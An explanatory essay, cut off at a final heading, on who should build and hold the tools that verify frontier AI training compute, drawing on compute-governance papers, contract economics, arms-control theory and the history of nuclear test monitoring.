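# Who should build and hold the tools that verify frontier AI training: governments or companies?

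## What is verified, with which tools, and what it means to provide them

Verification of AI training means that an outsider checks what a company or state says about the computing it used to build an AI model. A model is built in a training run, in which thousands of specialized chips in a data centre process a large body of data for weeks or months and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Laws in Europe and California already impose duties on developers who carry out the largest runs, and researchers have drafted international agreements that would forbid some runs. These rules can be enforced only if someone can measure a run, which requires tools ranging from satellites and power meters to chips that produce digitally signed records about themselves. Governments, international bodies, chip makers, cloud companies, start-ups and auditors could all supply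 these tools, but they differ in what they can build and in who would believe them.

Research on the subject goes back to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* by Brundage, Avin and colleagues (April 2020), a report on how outsiders could check AI developers' claims. By then, companies had published many ethics principles that outsiders could not test. The report's ten recommendations include a task force on third-party auditing, security features for AI chips, and a trial in which a laboratory would account in great detail for the computing power used in one project. Brundage and colleagues also saw that an auditor could use such accounts to notice when a company had more computing power than it had reported using, and ask where the rest went.

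Three years later, Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, narrowed the question to large training runs that break an agreed rule, and designed a monitoring system to detect them. (Chinchilla was a 2022 language model.) Later papers keep Shavit's terms. The prover is the party whose computing is under scrutiny, and the verifier is the party that checks its claims. Shavit assumes that the prover is willing to cheat, but only if it expects to look innocent afterwards.

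### Why the rules aim at compute

Anyone can copy data, algorithms and finished weights at almost no cost, but chips are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists four properties that make computing power, or compute, a practical target for rules: a large cluster can be detected, its owner can exclude others from it, the amount of computation it does can be measured, and very few companies make the parts. One manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) adds that a single firm, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed to produce these chips.

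The unit of account is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, one elementary piece of arithmetic. A chip's speed is a number of such operations per second, FLOP/s. The training compute of a run is then

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that chips reach in practice, since they spend some time waiting for data or for one another. Shavit uses a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s for Nvidia's H100 chip. At 40% utilization, 50,000 of these chips would perform roughly 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10,000 H100s with a facility of about 10 megawatts, so this cluster would need about 50 megawatts and a correspondingly large building.

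Some of the four factors are harder for an outsider to check than others. An inspector can count chips, but utilization depends on software that only the prover sees. At 25% utilization, the same cluster would produce 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Peak speed also changes with the number format the chip uses, and Brundage and colleagues warned that training in mixed formats makes reported totals hard to compare.

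Errors of this size can change whether a run counts as above a legal threshold. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* page still gives that figure in the text consolidated to 27 July 2026. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, applies above 10^26 operations, and the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. Its heaviest duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, according to the National Law Review. The example cluster would cross the European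 threshold on its sixth day and the Californian one after about 58 days. At 25% utilization, it would end its 90 days just short of the Californian threshold.

The European threshold is starting to look low. The Austrian regulator RTR estimates that training Llama 3 405B, an openly available model from Meta, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, as Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote for the news service MLex that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months. The European Commission can amend the threshold but had not committed to doing so at the time.

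A rule can also set its threshold by computing speed instead of total work. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, revoked in January 2025, required reports on clusters above 10^20 operations per second with fast networking. The example cluster peaks at half that speed, so it would have stayed below this threshold while completing a run well above California's threshold for total work. A verifier therefore has to know which quantity the rule uses before choosing an instrument.

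Regulators currently rely mostly on what developers report. Ansari compared the European, American and British arrangements and found that none included an independent technical way to confirm reported compute. Compute is also only a proxy for danger. Sastry and colleagues concede that some narrow models could do great harm with little compute, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability.

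### What a verifier may want to know

The simplest claim is that the prover's chips are in the places it named and that it has no other chips. A second claim is about how many operations the chips performed over some period. The verifier compares that number with a threshold.

A third concerns the kind of work the chips do. The same chips can train a new model or run a finished one for users (inference), and a rule may limit training but not inference. Chips that train a model together exchange large volumes of data, whereas a cluster answering users in text sends out very little. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore suggests capping the data link out of each small group of chips, so that the group can still serve users but cannot usefully join a larger training run.

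The verifier may also want to know whether the model passed agreed tests, such as tests of its ability to assist a cyberattack. The verifier then needs confidence in the tests and proof that the tested model is the one the developer trained or deployed.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws a distinction between declared and undeclared computing that applies across these claims. A prover may tell the truth about every run it declares and still break the rule in a run it never mentions. One answer is compute accounting, in which the prover documents what its chips did, hour by hour, until the unexplained remainder is too small for a violation. In the example above, an unexplained tenth of the chips' work would leave room for a hidden run of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the European threshold, while a twentieth would leave room for 7.8 × 10^24,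 which is under it. This accounting covers only known data centres, and searching for unknown ones is a separate task with different tools.

### The tools

**Satellites** photograph sites in visible or infrared light. Data centres can be recognised by their cooling equipment, and Koopmanschap and Barten judge detection reliable above about 10 megawatts. The images can show that a facility exists and roughly how large it is, but not what its chips are doing.

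**Power meters** record the electricity that a chip, a server or a whole building draws over time. A long, steady, heavy load fits a training run, though a climate simulation can look much the same. Power readings alone limit the possible hidden computing only weakly, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*

**Network taps** copy or fingerprint the data passing through a cable. Some designs place them between the chips of a cluster, but *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) places its tap on the link between the data centre and the outside world. The tap timestamps the traffic and computes a hash, a short code that changes if any of the data changes. The prover must later show that its declared work matches the hashed traffic.

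**Recomputation** means rerunning part of the declared work to see whether the results match. Repeating an entire run would take as much compute as the original, so the verifier reruns only a sample. The verifier also needs machines that both sides trust with the prover's secret code and data.

**Attestation** is a signed statement from a chip about its identity and the software it is running. The delay before a signed reply arrives also gives a rough idea of where the chip is. Both depend on a secret key inside the chip, and anyone who extracts the key can forge the chip's replies.

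**Usage records** are the logs that cloud companies already keep for billing and fraud detection. They include details such as how many chips a customer rented, of what type and for how long. Ansari rates them as deployable today. They cover one provider at a time and don't cover developers who run their own data centres.

**Model evaluations** test what a finished model can do by giving it tasks. They are more directly relevant to risk than any count of operations, but Scher and Thiergart say the science behind them is still in its early stages.

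People can do some of the work of this equipment. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspection of data centres can often substitute for technology that does not yet exist. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work among their six layers of verification.

Shavit's design combines several of these tools. At random moments, each chip saves a hash of the weights in its memory. The prover keeps a transcript of every run, including its data, settings and intermediate weights. The verifier recomputes parts of the run to confirm that the transcript leads to the saved hashes. Inspectors then examine a random sample of chips for missing logs and signs of tampering.

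The size of that sample follows from simple probability. Suppose a forbidden run takes H operations over T days on chips that each perform *a* operations a day. It needs at least H/(aT) chips. If the prover owns C chips, a randomly drawn one belongs to the run with probability H/(aTC), and the chance that *s* independent draws all miss is

(1 − H/(aTC))^s

The verifier raises *s* until this chance is small enough; Shavit's full formula also allows for chips that happened to save no hash. Shavit calculates that, for a prover with 100,000 H100s, a 90% chance of detecting a run the size of GPT-3's (3.1 × 10^23 FLOP) within 30 days would require about 24,300 inspections a year. A run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP would require about 60, because larger runs use more of the prover's chips and are more likely to be sampled. Shavit estimates that some 232 inspectors could watch for runs of 10^25 FLOP across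 ten million chips worldwide, fewer than the 280 nuclear inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

### Four jobs in one word

Shavit's scheme needs logging software from the chip maker, transcripts from the prover, and inspectors from another party. Providing verification can therefore be divided into four jobs: paying for a tool, building it, holding it, and operating it, which includes reading its results.

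A government research agency could pay to develop a power meter for a data centre's supply line, and an instrument company could build it. An international body could hold the meter, owning it and keeping it under seal for as long as an agreement lasts, while an auditing firm operated it and judged whether the readings fit the declared work. Other combinations are just as possible. For example, the data-centre company could buy the meter, keep it in its own cabinet and send the regulator a monthly file.

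Each job can fail in a different way. A funder can lose interest before the device is ready, and a builder can leave a back door in it. The holder can route some of the supply around the meter. Whoever reads the results can overlook a violation to please a paying client, or leak what the readings reveal about the prover's business. Proposing that "government" or "industry" should provide the meter doesn't make clear which of these risks would be removed.

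Some tools are hard to divide in this way. With attestation, the chip maker builds the tool into the chip and signs the software that the chip reports on, while the prover has the chip in its own building. Shavit points out that the verifier may then have to worry that the chip maker and the prover will collude, using a back door in the software to switch off the logging.

### Inside one country and between rivals

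How much each job matters depends on who is checking whom. In what Shavit calls domestic oversight, a government checks companies on its own territory. It can order them to keep records and prosecute them for falsifying them, so even imperfect tools such as cloud records can be useful. The main doubts about a supplier here are its competence, its price and its independence from the company under audit.

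Under international oversight, the verifier has to check a state. A state can use professional hackers to evade verification and force several firms to contribute chips to one hidden training run. It also has unlimited physical access to its own chips, and Shavit takes it as generally understood that this is enough to defeat their built-in protections. Inspectors therefore check the chips for the damage that most such attacks leave.

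Between rivals, it also matters who built the tool. Chinese hosts could suspect an American-built meter in their data centre of spying, and Washington could suspect a Chinese-built one of being rigged, even if both record the current correctly. Better sensors would not reassure a party that distrusts the manufacturer. Baker and colleagues therefore call for devices that both sides have vetted, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board raises the possibility of neutral data centres that the parties would build and guard together.

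According to Ansari, the tools that treaties would need most are the furthest from ready. Ansari cites an estimate that mechanisms built into the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips carry them. The experts behind the UN board's brief disagree far more widely about hardware that could satisfy rival states. Some expect production at scale after two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others think it is impossible.

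## What economics and arms-control theory predict about each kind of provider

Optimists put the cost of hardware that rival states would accept at tens of millions of dollars, a small sum for a large state or a leading AI company. Economic theory suggests that each may still wait for somebody else to pay, because a verification tool for an international agreement is close to a public good. Once the tool exists, every party to the agreement benefits, including those that paid nothing.

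### Who would pay

Suppose a tool costs 100 to develop, and seven parties would each gain 40 from an agreement that requires it. Once the tool exists, the agreement has a 50% chance of happening. Each party therefore expects to gain 20, so none will spend 100 on its own, even though together they expect to gain 140.

If all seven parties shared the cost equally, each would pay about 14.3 and gain a net 5.7. But a party that refuses while the other six pay still gets its full 20. With two refusals, the remaining five pay 20 each and only break even, and a third refusal ends the project. A state with much more at stake than the others, one that valued the agreement at more than 200, would build the tool alone and let the others use it.

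The odds of an agreement matter as much as the tool's price. Below a chance of about 36%, even the seven together would expect to gain less than the tool costs. These odds can shift quickly. New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) links some arms-control agreements to the uncertainty that comes with leadership changes or social unrest. Whoever pays for a tool years in advance therefore takes a political risk as well as a technical one.

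A commercial customer, such as a cloud company that wants to catch people misusing rented chips, might also be willing to pay 110 for the tool. A supplier that builds the full tool for 100 then makes a profit of 10. But if 60 of the 100 goes into protection against a hostile state, which this customer does not need, the supplier can leave that protection out and make 70. The supplier then has a reason to build the tool, but to secure it only against thieves, careless staff and dishonest customers.

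The seven parties still need the missing protection, which costs 60. Each expects a benefit of only 20 from it, or 140 in total, so at least four must split the cost for each of them to come out ahead. The commercial sale has lowered the public bill, but each party is still tempted to let the others pay it. The sale may not lower the bill by much if the protection has to be part of the design from the start. Baker and colleagues warn that insecure AI chips may need replacing and that the strongest network taps require redesigned hardware next to the chips.

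### What a contract can secure

A government can pay for a tool and have a company build it. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) examines when a government should provide a service with its own staff and when it should hire a private supplier. If a contract could specify everything, the choice would not matter, because the government could demand the same result from either. Real contracts are incomplete, and whoever owns the facility decides anything the contract doesn't cover.

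In their model, a manager can put effort *e* into cutting costs and effort *i* into improving quality. The cost cut saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e), and the improvement adds β(i). Both sides can see these effects, but neither can prove them in court. A private owner makes the cost cut without asking anyone and keeps the whole saving. To profit from an improvement, the owner has to negotiate a higher price, and gets half of what it is worth. A public employee needs permission for both and receives only λ/2 of the net gain, where λ is the share of the gain that the government would lose by replacing the employee. With one unit of effort costing 1, effort stops where:

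- for the best social result, c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 and β′(i) = 1
- under a private owner, c′(e) = 1 and ½β′(i) = 1
- under a public employee, (λ/2)[c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1 and (λ/2)β′(i) = 1

The private owner's condition omits b, the damage to quality, so the owner cuts costs too far. The government employee does too little both to cut costs and to improve quality.

Suppose the maker of a power meter could switch to a cheaper enclosure, which would save 10, lower the meter's value to the government by 8 and take 5 of effort to work out. Society would lose 3, but a private supplier would gain 5 and so would make the change. A public employee would not, because they would receive at most 1, half of what remains after subtracting the lost value from the saving. If an improvement were instead worth 10 and required 4 of effort, the private supplier would bargain for 5 and make it, while an employee with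 λ = 0.5 would get 2.5 and would not. Hart and colleagues conclude that private supply is always cheaper, but that its quality can be better or worse.

They also assume that the damage from a cost cut never exceeds the saving. That assumption can easily fail in security, where a cheaper seal may make the whole meter worthless once a hostile state learns to open it. This strengthens the case for public provision if a contract really cannot specify resistance to a hostile state.

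The paper's examples include a case for each kind of provider. Hart and colleagues favour private weapons makers because the buyer can specify the performance it wants and innovation matters a great deal. They would keep foreign policy inside government because nobody can list in advance what it will require, and a contractor could charge for every change of policy.

A meter resembles a weapon in that the buyer can specify its accuracy, its false-alarm rate (the share of permitted activity it wrongly flags) and the number of hours its enclosure must withstand a given set of tools. But a meter can keep giving normal readings after an intruder has altered it, so its failure may go unnoticed in a way that a missile missing its target would not. The buyer also cannot test the meter against attacks that nobody has invented yet.

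Detailed standards do not always close such gaps. The American Correctional Association had 463 standards for adult prisons, but Hart and colleagues found that most required written procedures rather than results, and that the rule on the use of force was vague. The contractor ESMOR won the contract for an immigration detention centre in New Jersey with a low bid and hired former warehouse guards, which the contract allowed. It also broke the contract's training requirements, and the immigration service failed to enforce them. A riot broke out at the centre in June 1995. A security certificate for a meter could fail in the same way if it confirms that the supplier has a procedure but not that the procedure would stop a capable attacker.

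Better testing would let a contract cover more. A government could withhold payment until independent attackers have tried and failed to defeat the device. Baker and colleagues list as unsolved the problem of checking whether a scan of a finished chip matches its published design. If engineers solve it, a buyer could write the absence of hidden circuits into a contract. For now, a contract can only partly guarantee resistance to a hostile state. That favours hiring companies to manufacture the tools but giving the final testing, the secret keys and the approval of software updates to someone other than the supplier.

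### How proof of compliance can help a spy

Hart and colleagues consider a single government buying on behalf of its own society. Two rival states have no common buyer, and what reassures one may endanger the other. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models this conflict. In the model, monitoring has to reveal enough to deter the prover from cheating, but not so much that the verifier would rather use the information to attack or to win an arms race.

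Without discounting of future gains, the condition for deterring secret cheating is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period (not the λ of the employment model), and τ is the chance that monitoring catches it. S is the surplus from the agreement, which the verifier can offer as a reward and withdraw as a punishment. G is how much more the prover gets by succeeding than it would get under punishment, and k is the cost of trying.

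With S = 10, G = 50, k = 1 and λ = 0.1, monitoring must catch at least a third of attempts in each period. If λ alone rises to 0.2, it must catch at least 87.5%. Faster cheating therefore requires much closer monitoring. This matters for AI because a training run can finish within weeks or months, while the battleships of the 1920s took years to build.

The detection rate also has an upper limit, which depends on what else the monitoring reveals. Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring revealed nothing else of military value, some imperfect level of it would always make an agreement possible. Otherwise, an agreement is possible only if the detection rate needed to deter cheating is lower than the rate at which the prover's exposure becomes too dangerous. They leave the cost of monitoring out of the model because it is usually negligible compared with the cost of arming or war. If that is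 also true for AI, reluctance to pay could delay the tools but would rarely prevent an agreement in the end.

Iraq after the Gulf War is their starkest case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, so inspecting it would have exposed his security arrangements while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

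Inspections can also endanger a state by revealing its weakness. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks had fallen, which could have led France to doubt British guarantees. The great powers did agree to limit large warships, which they could count through spies and newspapers without inspections. The cases fit the theory well, but Coe and Vaynman chose them to illustrate a range of settings, and none involves monitoring what a computer does.

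How severe this conflict is for an agreement on AI depends on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) classified 24 military technologies by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. The more integrated a technology is, the more an inspector might learn about other things. States failed to reach agreements on almost every highly integrated technology whose military and civilian uses were hard to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone".

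Claims about what chips are used for seem to fall into this zone, since training and inference run on the same hardware, whose memory may hold trade secrets and government data alongside a forbidden training run. Claims about the location and size of data centres should be easier to settle, because the buildings are large and visible from outside. But Vaynman and Volpe do not treat technology as decisive, and a tool that revealed only the answer to an agreed question would make claims about chip use less dangerous to check.

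Such a tool also has to convince the party it monitors. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Vaynman (2021) says this requires demonstrable control, meaning that the verifier can limit what it collects and prove that it has done so. A fixed camera allows more of this control than a human inspector, because its resolution and field of view are known, while an inspector can look around and nobody can check what the inspector remembers. Well-known and even outdated instruments are better in this respect than secret or poorly understood ones, because both sides know what the well-known ones can reveal. Vaynman expects AI-based analysis to make control harder to demonstrate, since the monitored party cannot tell what an adversary's algorithm will infer from data that look harmless.

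### When the tool comes from the other side

The fear that a rival's meter spies on its host and the fear that it is rigged affect different parts of the model. Fear of spying reduces how much monitoring the prover will accept, because the prover has to plan for the most revealing device it cannot rule out.

The more a verifier suspects that a device is rigged, the lower the detection rate it can count on. Suppose a sound device would catch 90% of attempts and a rigged one would catch none. If the verifier puts the chance of rigging at *q*, the effective detection rate is 0.9(1 − q). An agreement can tolerate less doubt about the supplier when the prover can cheat faster, because monitoring must then catch a larger share of attempts. In the example where it must catch a third, the agreement survives if *q* is no higher than 63%, but where it must catch 87.5%, a *q* of 3% breaks the agreement.

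Private ownership does not remove either fear. If a government can order a firm to add a function, hand over data or keep quiet about both, a rival government must treat the firm's device much like a state-built one. Selling a state laboratory to investors in the same country would change the supplier's incentives but would not reduce this problem.

A neutral supplier should do better, and Coe and Vaynman agree that in principle a trusted third party could avoid the conflict altogether by seeing everything and reporting only whether the prover had complied. But an international label on the equipment is not enough, because each side must believe that the third party is impartial and that the other side's spies have not infiltrated it. Iraq shows that the second condition can fail.

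A rival's involvement does not always rule a tool out. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles became possible after American officials devised a sensor for a missile factory that recognised banned missiles without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Both governments accepted this more limited monitoring, although it could miss some violations. Acceptance depended on how much the device could reveal and whether both sides could be sure of that limit. A company that guards its design as a trade secret may find it harder to offer that assurance than a government willing to publish its design.

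### The case for companies and the case against governments

Companies have several advantages. A private supplier keeps more of the gain from a good idea than a public employee does, so it should develop tools faster. Chip makers can put a secret key into a chip during manufacture, which no outside agency can do afterwards. Cloud companies already control access to the machines many AI developers depend on. Trager (2025), in *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, suggests that these companies could act as intermediaries for regulators, as financial institutions do. Companies can also spread development costs over many customers. Baker and colleagues note that some security features useful for verification are already common in AI chips because customers want protection from ordinary cyberattacks.

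These arguments are most persuasive within one country. Trager proposes intermediaries for domestic systems but treats systems someone else controls as a separate problem, because the other party can choose which signals to send. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges of on-chip verification, so a chip maker's privileged access is itself a source of suspicion. Civilian customers pay for the protection they themselves want. Incentives strong enough to speed up invention also reward hidden cost-cutting.

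Competition between suppliers would restrain that cost-cutting only if buyers could recognise good quality and wanted it. Hart and colleagues expect competition to work better for schools than for hospitals, because patients often cannot tell when a hospital has skimped on their care. Verification has a further problem when the inspected party chooses and pays its inspector, because that party may prefer a lenient one.

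The usual complaint about governments is that they buy slowly. The employment model supports a version of this complaint, because employees who need permission for every change and receive little of the benefit have little reason to innovate. Politicians may also keep work in-house to reward supporters with jobs. But a government can act as an anchor customer, a buyer whose long contract makes a new product worth developing, and demand protection that commercial customers will not fund. Outsourcing carries political risks too, since in Hart and colleagues' model a corrupt politician can extract a larger bribe by privatizing, because a private owner expects a share of future profits, while a public manager whom the government can replace does not.

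State secrecy can both hinder and help verification. A government that accuses a rival on the basis of secret intelligence is asking others to trust it, and Vaynman argues that commercial satellite images can make such accusations easier to check. Secrecy can also deter cheating, because a prover that does not know what a satellite can see may not risk it. In 1979, American officials feared that the Soviet Union had learned enough about US reconnaissance satellites to hide from them. Secrecy is therefore useful for instruments that watch from outside but harmful for those that need the host's consent.

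The risk of political misuse is the most serious objection to government operation, at least domestically. A state that can inspect the computing of every large developer could steal their secrets or punish its critics. Baker and colleagues propose limiting verification to very large uses of compute and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement through the hardware. Giving the tools to a company would transfer this power rather than remove it. Hart and colleagues use the example of privately owned nuclear weapons, whose owner could threaten to withhold them in an emergency. A government can dismiss a suspect general at once, but it would have to wait for a company to break its contract before removing it. A company with sole control of the devices used to verify a treaty would have similar leverage on a smaller scale.

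### Predictions

If these arguments are sound, the record of real tools should show several patterns:

- Tools with ordinary customers, such as chip attestation and cloud records, should reach the market without treaty money. Their weak points should lie in attacks those customers do not fear, above all attacks by the machine's owner. A commercial product that withstood a state with months of physical access would count against the theory.
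- Tools whose main use is an agreement between rivals, such as jointly vetted network taps and trusted machines for recomputation, should remain prototypes unless governments or donors pay for them.
- In nuclear monitoring, states should have paid for sensors themselves. Equipment that worked inside a rival's facilities should have been simple, limited in what it recorded and open to examination by both sides.
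- Commercial suppliers should do best where observation needs no consent, as with satellite images, but their home governments should still be able to restrict what they sell or show.
- Auditors should report more violations when the audited company neither chooses nor pays them. If payment made no difference, the worry about lenient inspectors would lose much of its force.
- Tests of AI models should suffer from hidden cost-cutting, whoever runs them, wherever the client cannot judge how thorough they were. Government testers should have weaker reasons to cut corners, but also weaker reasons to improve their methods.

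## Nuclear monitoring: sensors paid for by states and inspection equipment both sides accepted

Governments have checked one another's nuclear weapons for more than sixty years, and that record offers a test of several of these predictions. Companies in the AI field already cite it. Amodo points to two precedents in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. One is Project Vela, an American programme to detect nuclear tests from a distance. The other is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet teams measured explosions at each other's test sites. Amodo builds verification hardware and would gain from a public programme of this kind.

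### Project Vela

Underground explosions were the hardest tests to detect because they shake the ground much as earthquakes do. Seismologists from East and West met in Geneva in 1958 and 1959 to compare seismographs, the instruments that record ground motion, but could not agree. *Seismograph diplomacy* attributes the disagreement partly to the political aims behind the scientific arguments. Existing stations were of limited help. The early networks, including a worldwide programme that Jesuit colleges began in 1900, operated essentially independently, according to the National Academies' *Early History of Seismic Networks and Instrumentation*.

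The US Department of Defense began the research that became Vela on 2 September 1959 and funded it through its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA). The aims were to detect smaller explosions, distinguish them from other events and develop methods of on-site inspection. The programme also covered explosions above ground. DARPA's *Vela* describes satellite sensors that supported the 1963 treaty banning tests in the atmosphere.

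According to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997), the US government spent $202 million on seismology before 1970. ARPA's yearly budgets for seismic research from 1970 to 1987 add up to another $262 million. Neither figure is adjusted for inflation. ARPA's budget fell from $31 million in 1970 to $8 million in 1979, then rose to $18 million in 1982. Satellites later received the larger share. In 1997, the Department of Energy budgeted $69.6 million for test-ban research, including $45.1 million for satellite systems and $11.6 million for seismic methods.

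Vela also paid for much of the Worldwide Standardized Seismograph Network. According to the National Academies' *The Worldwide Standardized Seismograph Network*, the US Coast and Geodetic Survey set up 123 stations, most of them at institutions that already studied earthquakes or seemed likely to. A committee of scientists chose proven instruments that needed little development. Each station had six seismometers, three for rapid vibrations and three for slow ones, and a crystal clock accurate to one part in ten million. A calibration pulse at the start and end of every record showed how the instrument responded, so researchers could compare records from any two stations. A central office copied and distributed the records.

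Scientists with no part in the treaty also benefited from this. The number of earthquakes that seismologists routinely located rose three- to fivefold in the 1960s. Inconsistencies in their findings about how faults had slipped fell from about 20% to less than 1%, and these findings became a main support for plate tectonics.

By 1967, Vela had contributed about $9 million to the network, American institutions more than $2.7 million and foreign ones perhaps more than $6.5 million. Running it cost less than $1 million a year, yet it nearly failed when Vela withdrew. The National Science Foundation and other agencies kept it going with partial grants, but by the mid-1970s three-quarters of the stations had gone five years without a maintenance visit, and the White House budget office had rejected a request for funding. Economic theory predicts this kind of neglect. The network had many users,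 but none would replace the military as its main funder, even though this would have cost a small fraction of what ARPA was spending on seismology.

The network's openness also had limits. According to *Seismograph diplomacy*, the United States presented the network to host countries as basic seismology and did not disclose its full surveillance purpose. *The Genesis of the Global Seismographic Network* reports that the network had about 115 stations across most of the non-communist world at its peak in the early 1970s. It therefore had to record Soviet tests from outside the Soviet Union.

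### A private group goes first

In 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental group, put American seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site. Mikhail Gorbachev had suspended Soviet testing in July 1985 and said that verification would not stand in the way of a ban, but the Reagan administration did not want one. The NRDC proposed that scientists from both countries jointly run seismic stations near each other's test sites. It signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences on 28 May 1986 and raised about $1 million in three weeks, according to *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (Cochran, 1987). Cochran negotiated the agreement and strongly favoured a test ban.

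The first station opened in Kazakhstan on 9 July, six weeks after the signing, and two more followed by the end of August. All three were about 200 kilometres from the test site. Foundations, including MacArthur and Carnegie, paid most of the American costs (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987, *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*). The Scripps Institution of Oceanography lent most of the first instruments, which came from commercial makers such as Teledyne Geotech and Kinemetrics. The Soviet side built the permanent sites, with boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep, and scientists from both countries operated the stations.

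The stations could help settle a dispute about whether the Soviet Union had complied with a 1974 treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. American officials suspected that it had exceeded the limit. Seismic waves lose less energy in the rock under Kazakhstan than in the rock under Nevada, so an explosion in Kazakhstan looks larger from far away than one of the same size in Nevada. The US government had not fully corrected for this difference. Recordings of Nevada tests at the Kazakh stations could supply the missing correction, because the government knew the size of its own tests and a wave loses as much energy travelling from Nevada to Kazakhstan as it does travelling the other way. Cochran reported that the preliminary data were consistent with Soviet compliance.

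Both governments could still obstruct the project. When Soviet testing resumed in February 1987, a military official flew to each station a few days before a test to shut down and seal the instruments. Delays in restarting them kept the stations off about half the time. Cochran said the stations were meant to show that unannounced tests could be caught, and that the NRDC now received advance notice of the announced ones. The United States limited visiting Soviet seismologists to seven days unless they first watched a nuclear test and a demonstration of its preferred measuring method.

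Reciprocal stations began operating near the Nevada site. At one of them, in Deep Springs, California, Soviet scientists detected a fairly small blast of conventional explosives 130 miles away, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S., Soviet Scientists Call Blast Tests a Success*. Public research money followed the private initiative. A grant abstract on Grantome, a research funding database, describes the Kazakh data as unique because earlier regional recordings had all come from countries to the south, such as Iran and India.

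*Советско-американский проект*, a Russian history of the project by Amramina and Pilipenko, concludes that non-governmental organizations can achieve what politicians cannot. The case supports the narrower claim that a private group moved faster than its own government and showed that American instruments could work on Soviet soil. The group could not keep the instruments running on the days that mattered most to the Soviet military, and it depended on seismology that Vela had funded earlier and on a partner that was a state academy.

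### The Joint Verification Experiment

The 150-kiloton limit came from the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in 1974. The treaty remained unratified for sixteen years, largely because the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about how to measure an explosion.

The Soviet Union preferred seismometers, which can work thousands of miles from an explosion, while the United States preferred a hydrodynamic method called CORRTEX. In this method, technicians lower a coaxial cable into a hole a few metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the end nearest the bomb, and instruments track how fast the cable shortens. This gives the speed of the shock wave, which a formula converts into the size of the explosion.

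Each side thought the other's method could be wrong by about a factor of two. American officials said seismic estimates could be off by as much as 100%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. Cochran made a similar objection to CORRTEX, because its result depends on the surrounding rock and the exact position of the cable, which an inspector would have to learn from the host. CORRTEX also required foreigners to work within metres of a bomb.

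The governments agreed in May 1988 to try both methods on two explosions, one in Nevada in August and one at the Soviet site of Semipalatinsk in September. Forty-five Soviet specialists worked in Nevada with their own trailers and recording equipment, and their cables ran towards a device buried 2,020 feet down. The Americans flew equipment to Semipalatinsk in military transport planes and used their own drilling rig there. Priestley, Walter and colleagues (1990) note in *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion of the joint verification experiment* that each team measured the explosion at the other's site hydrodynamically. They also recorded the Soviet explosion at four seismic stations up to 750 kilometres away.

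Each government also gave the other rock samples and the measured sizes of five earlier explosions, which they could use to check their seismic estimates. The Nevada explosion cost $25 million, within the usual range for a test there. The 105 pages of rules allowed searches of personal belongings, and Soviet inspectors searching under those rules found soil and rock from the test site in crates that three Americans had packed.

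The experiment made ratification possible in 1990, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada, thought its main result was personal contact with American nuclear physicists rather than the monitoring procedures. The two methods already existed, so the experiment mainly helped each side accept foreign equipment and judge how much to trust it.

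### How rivals share an instrument

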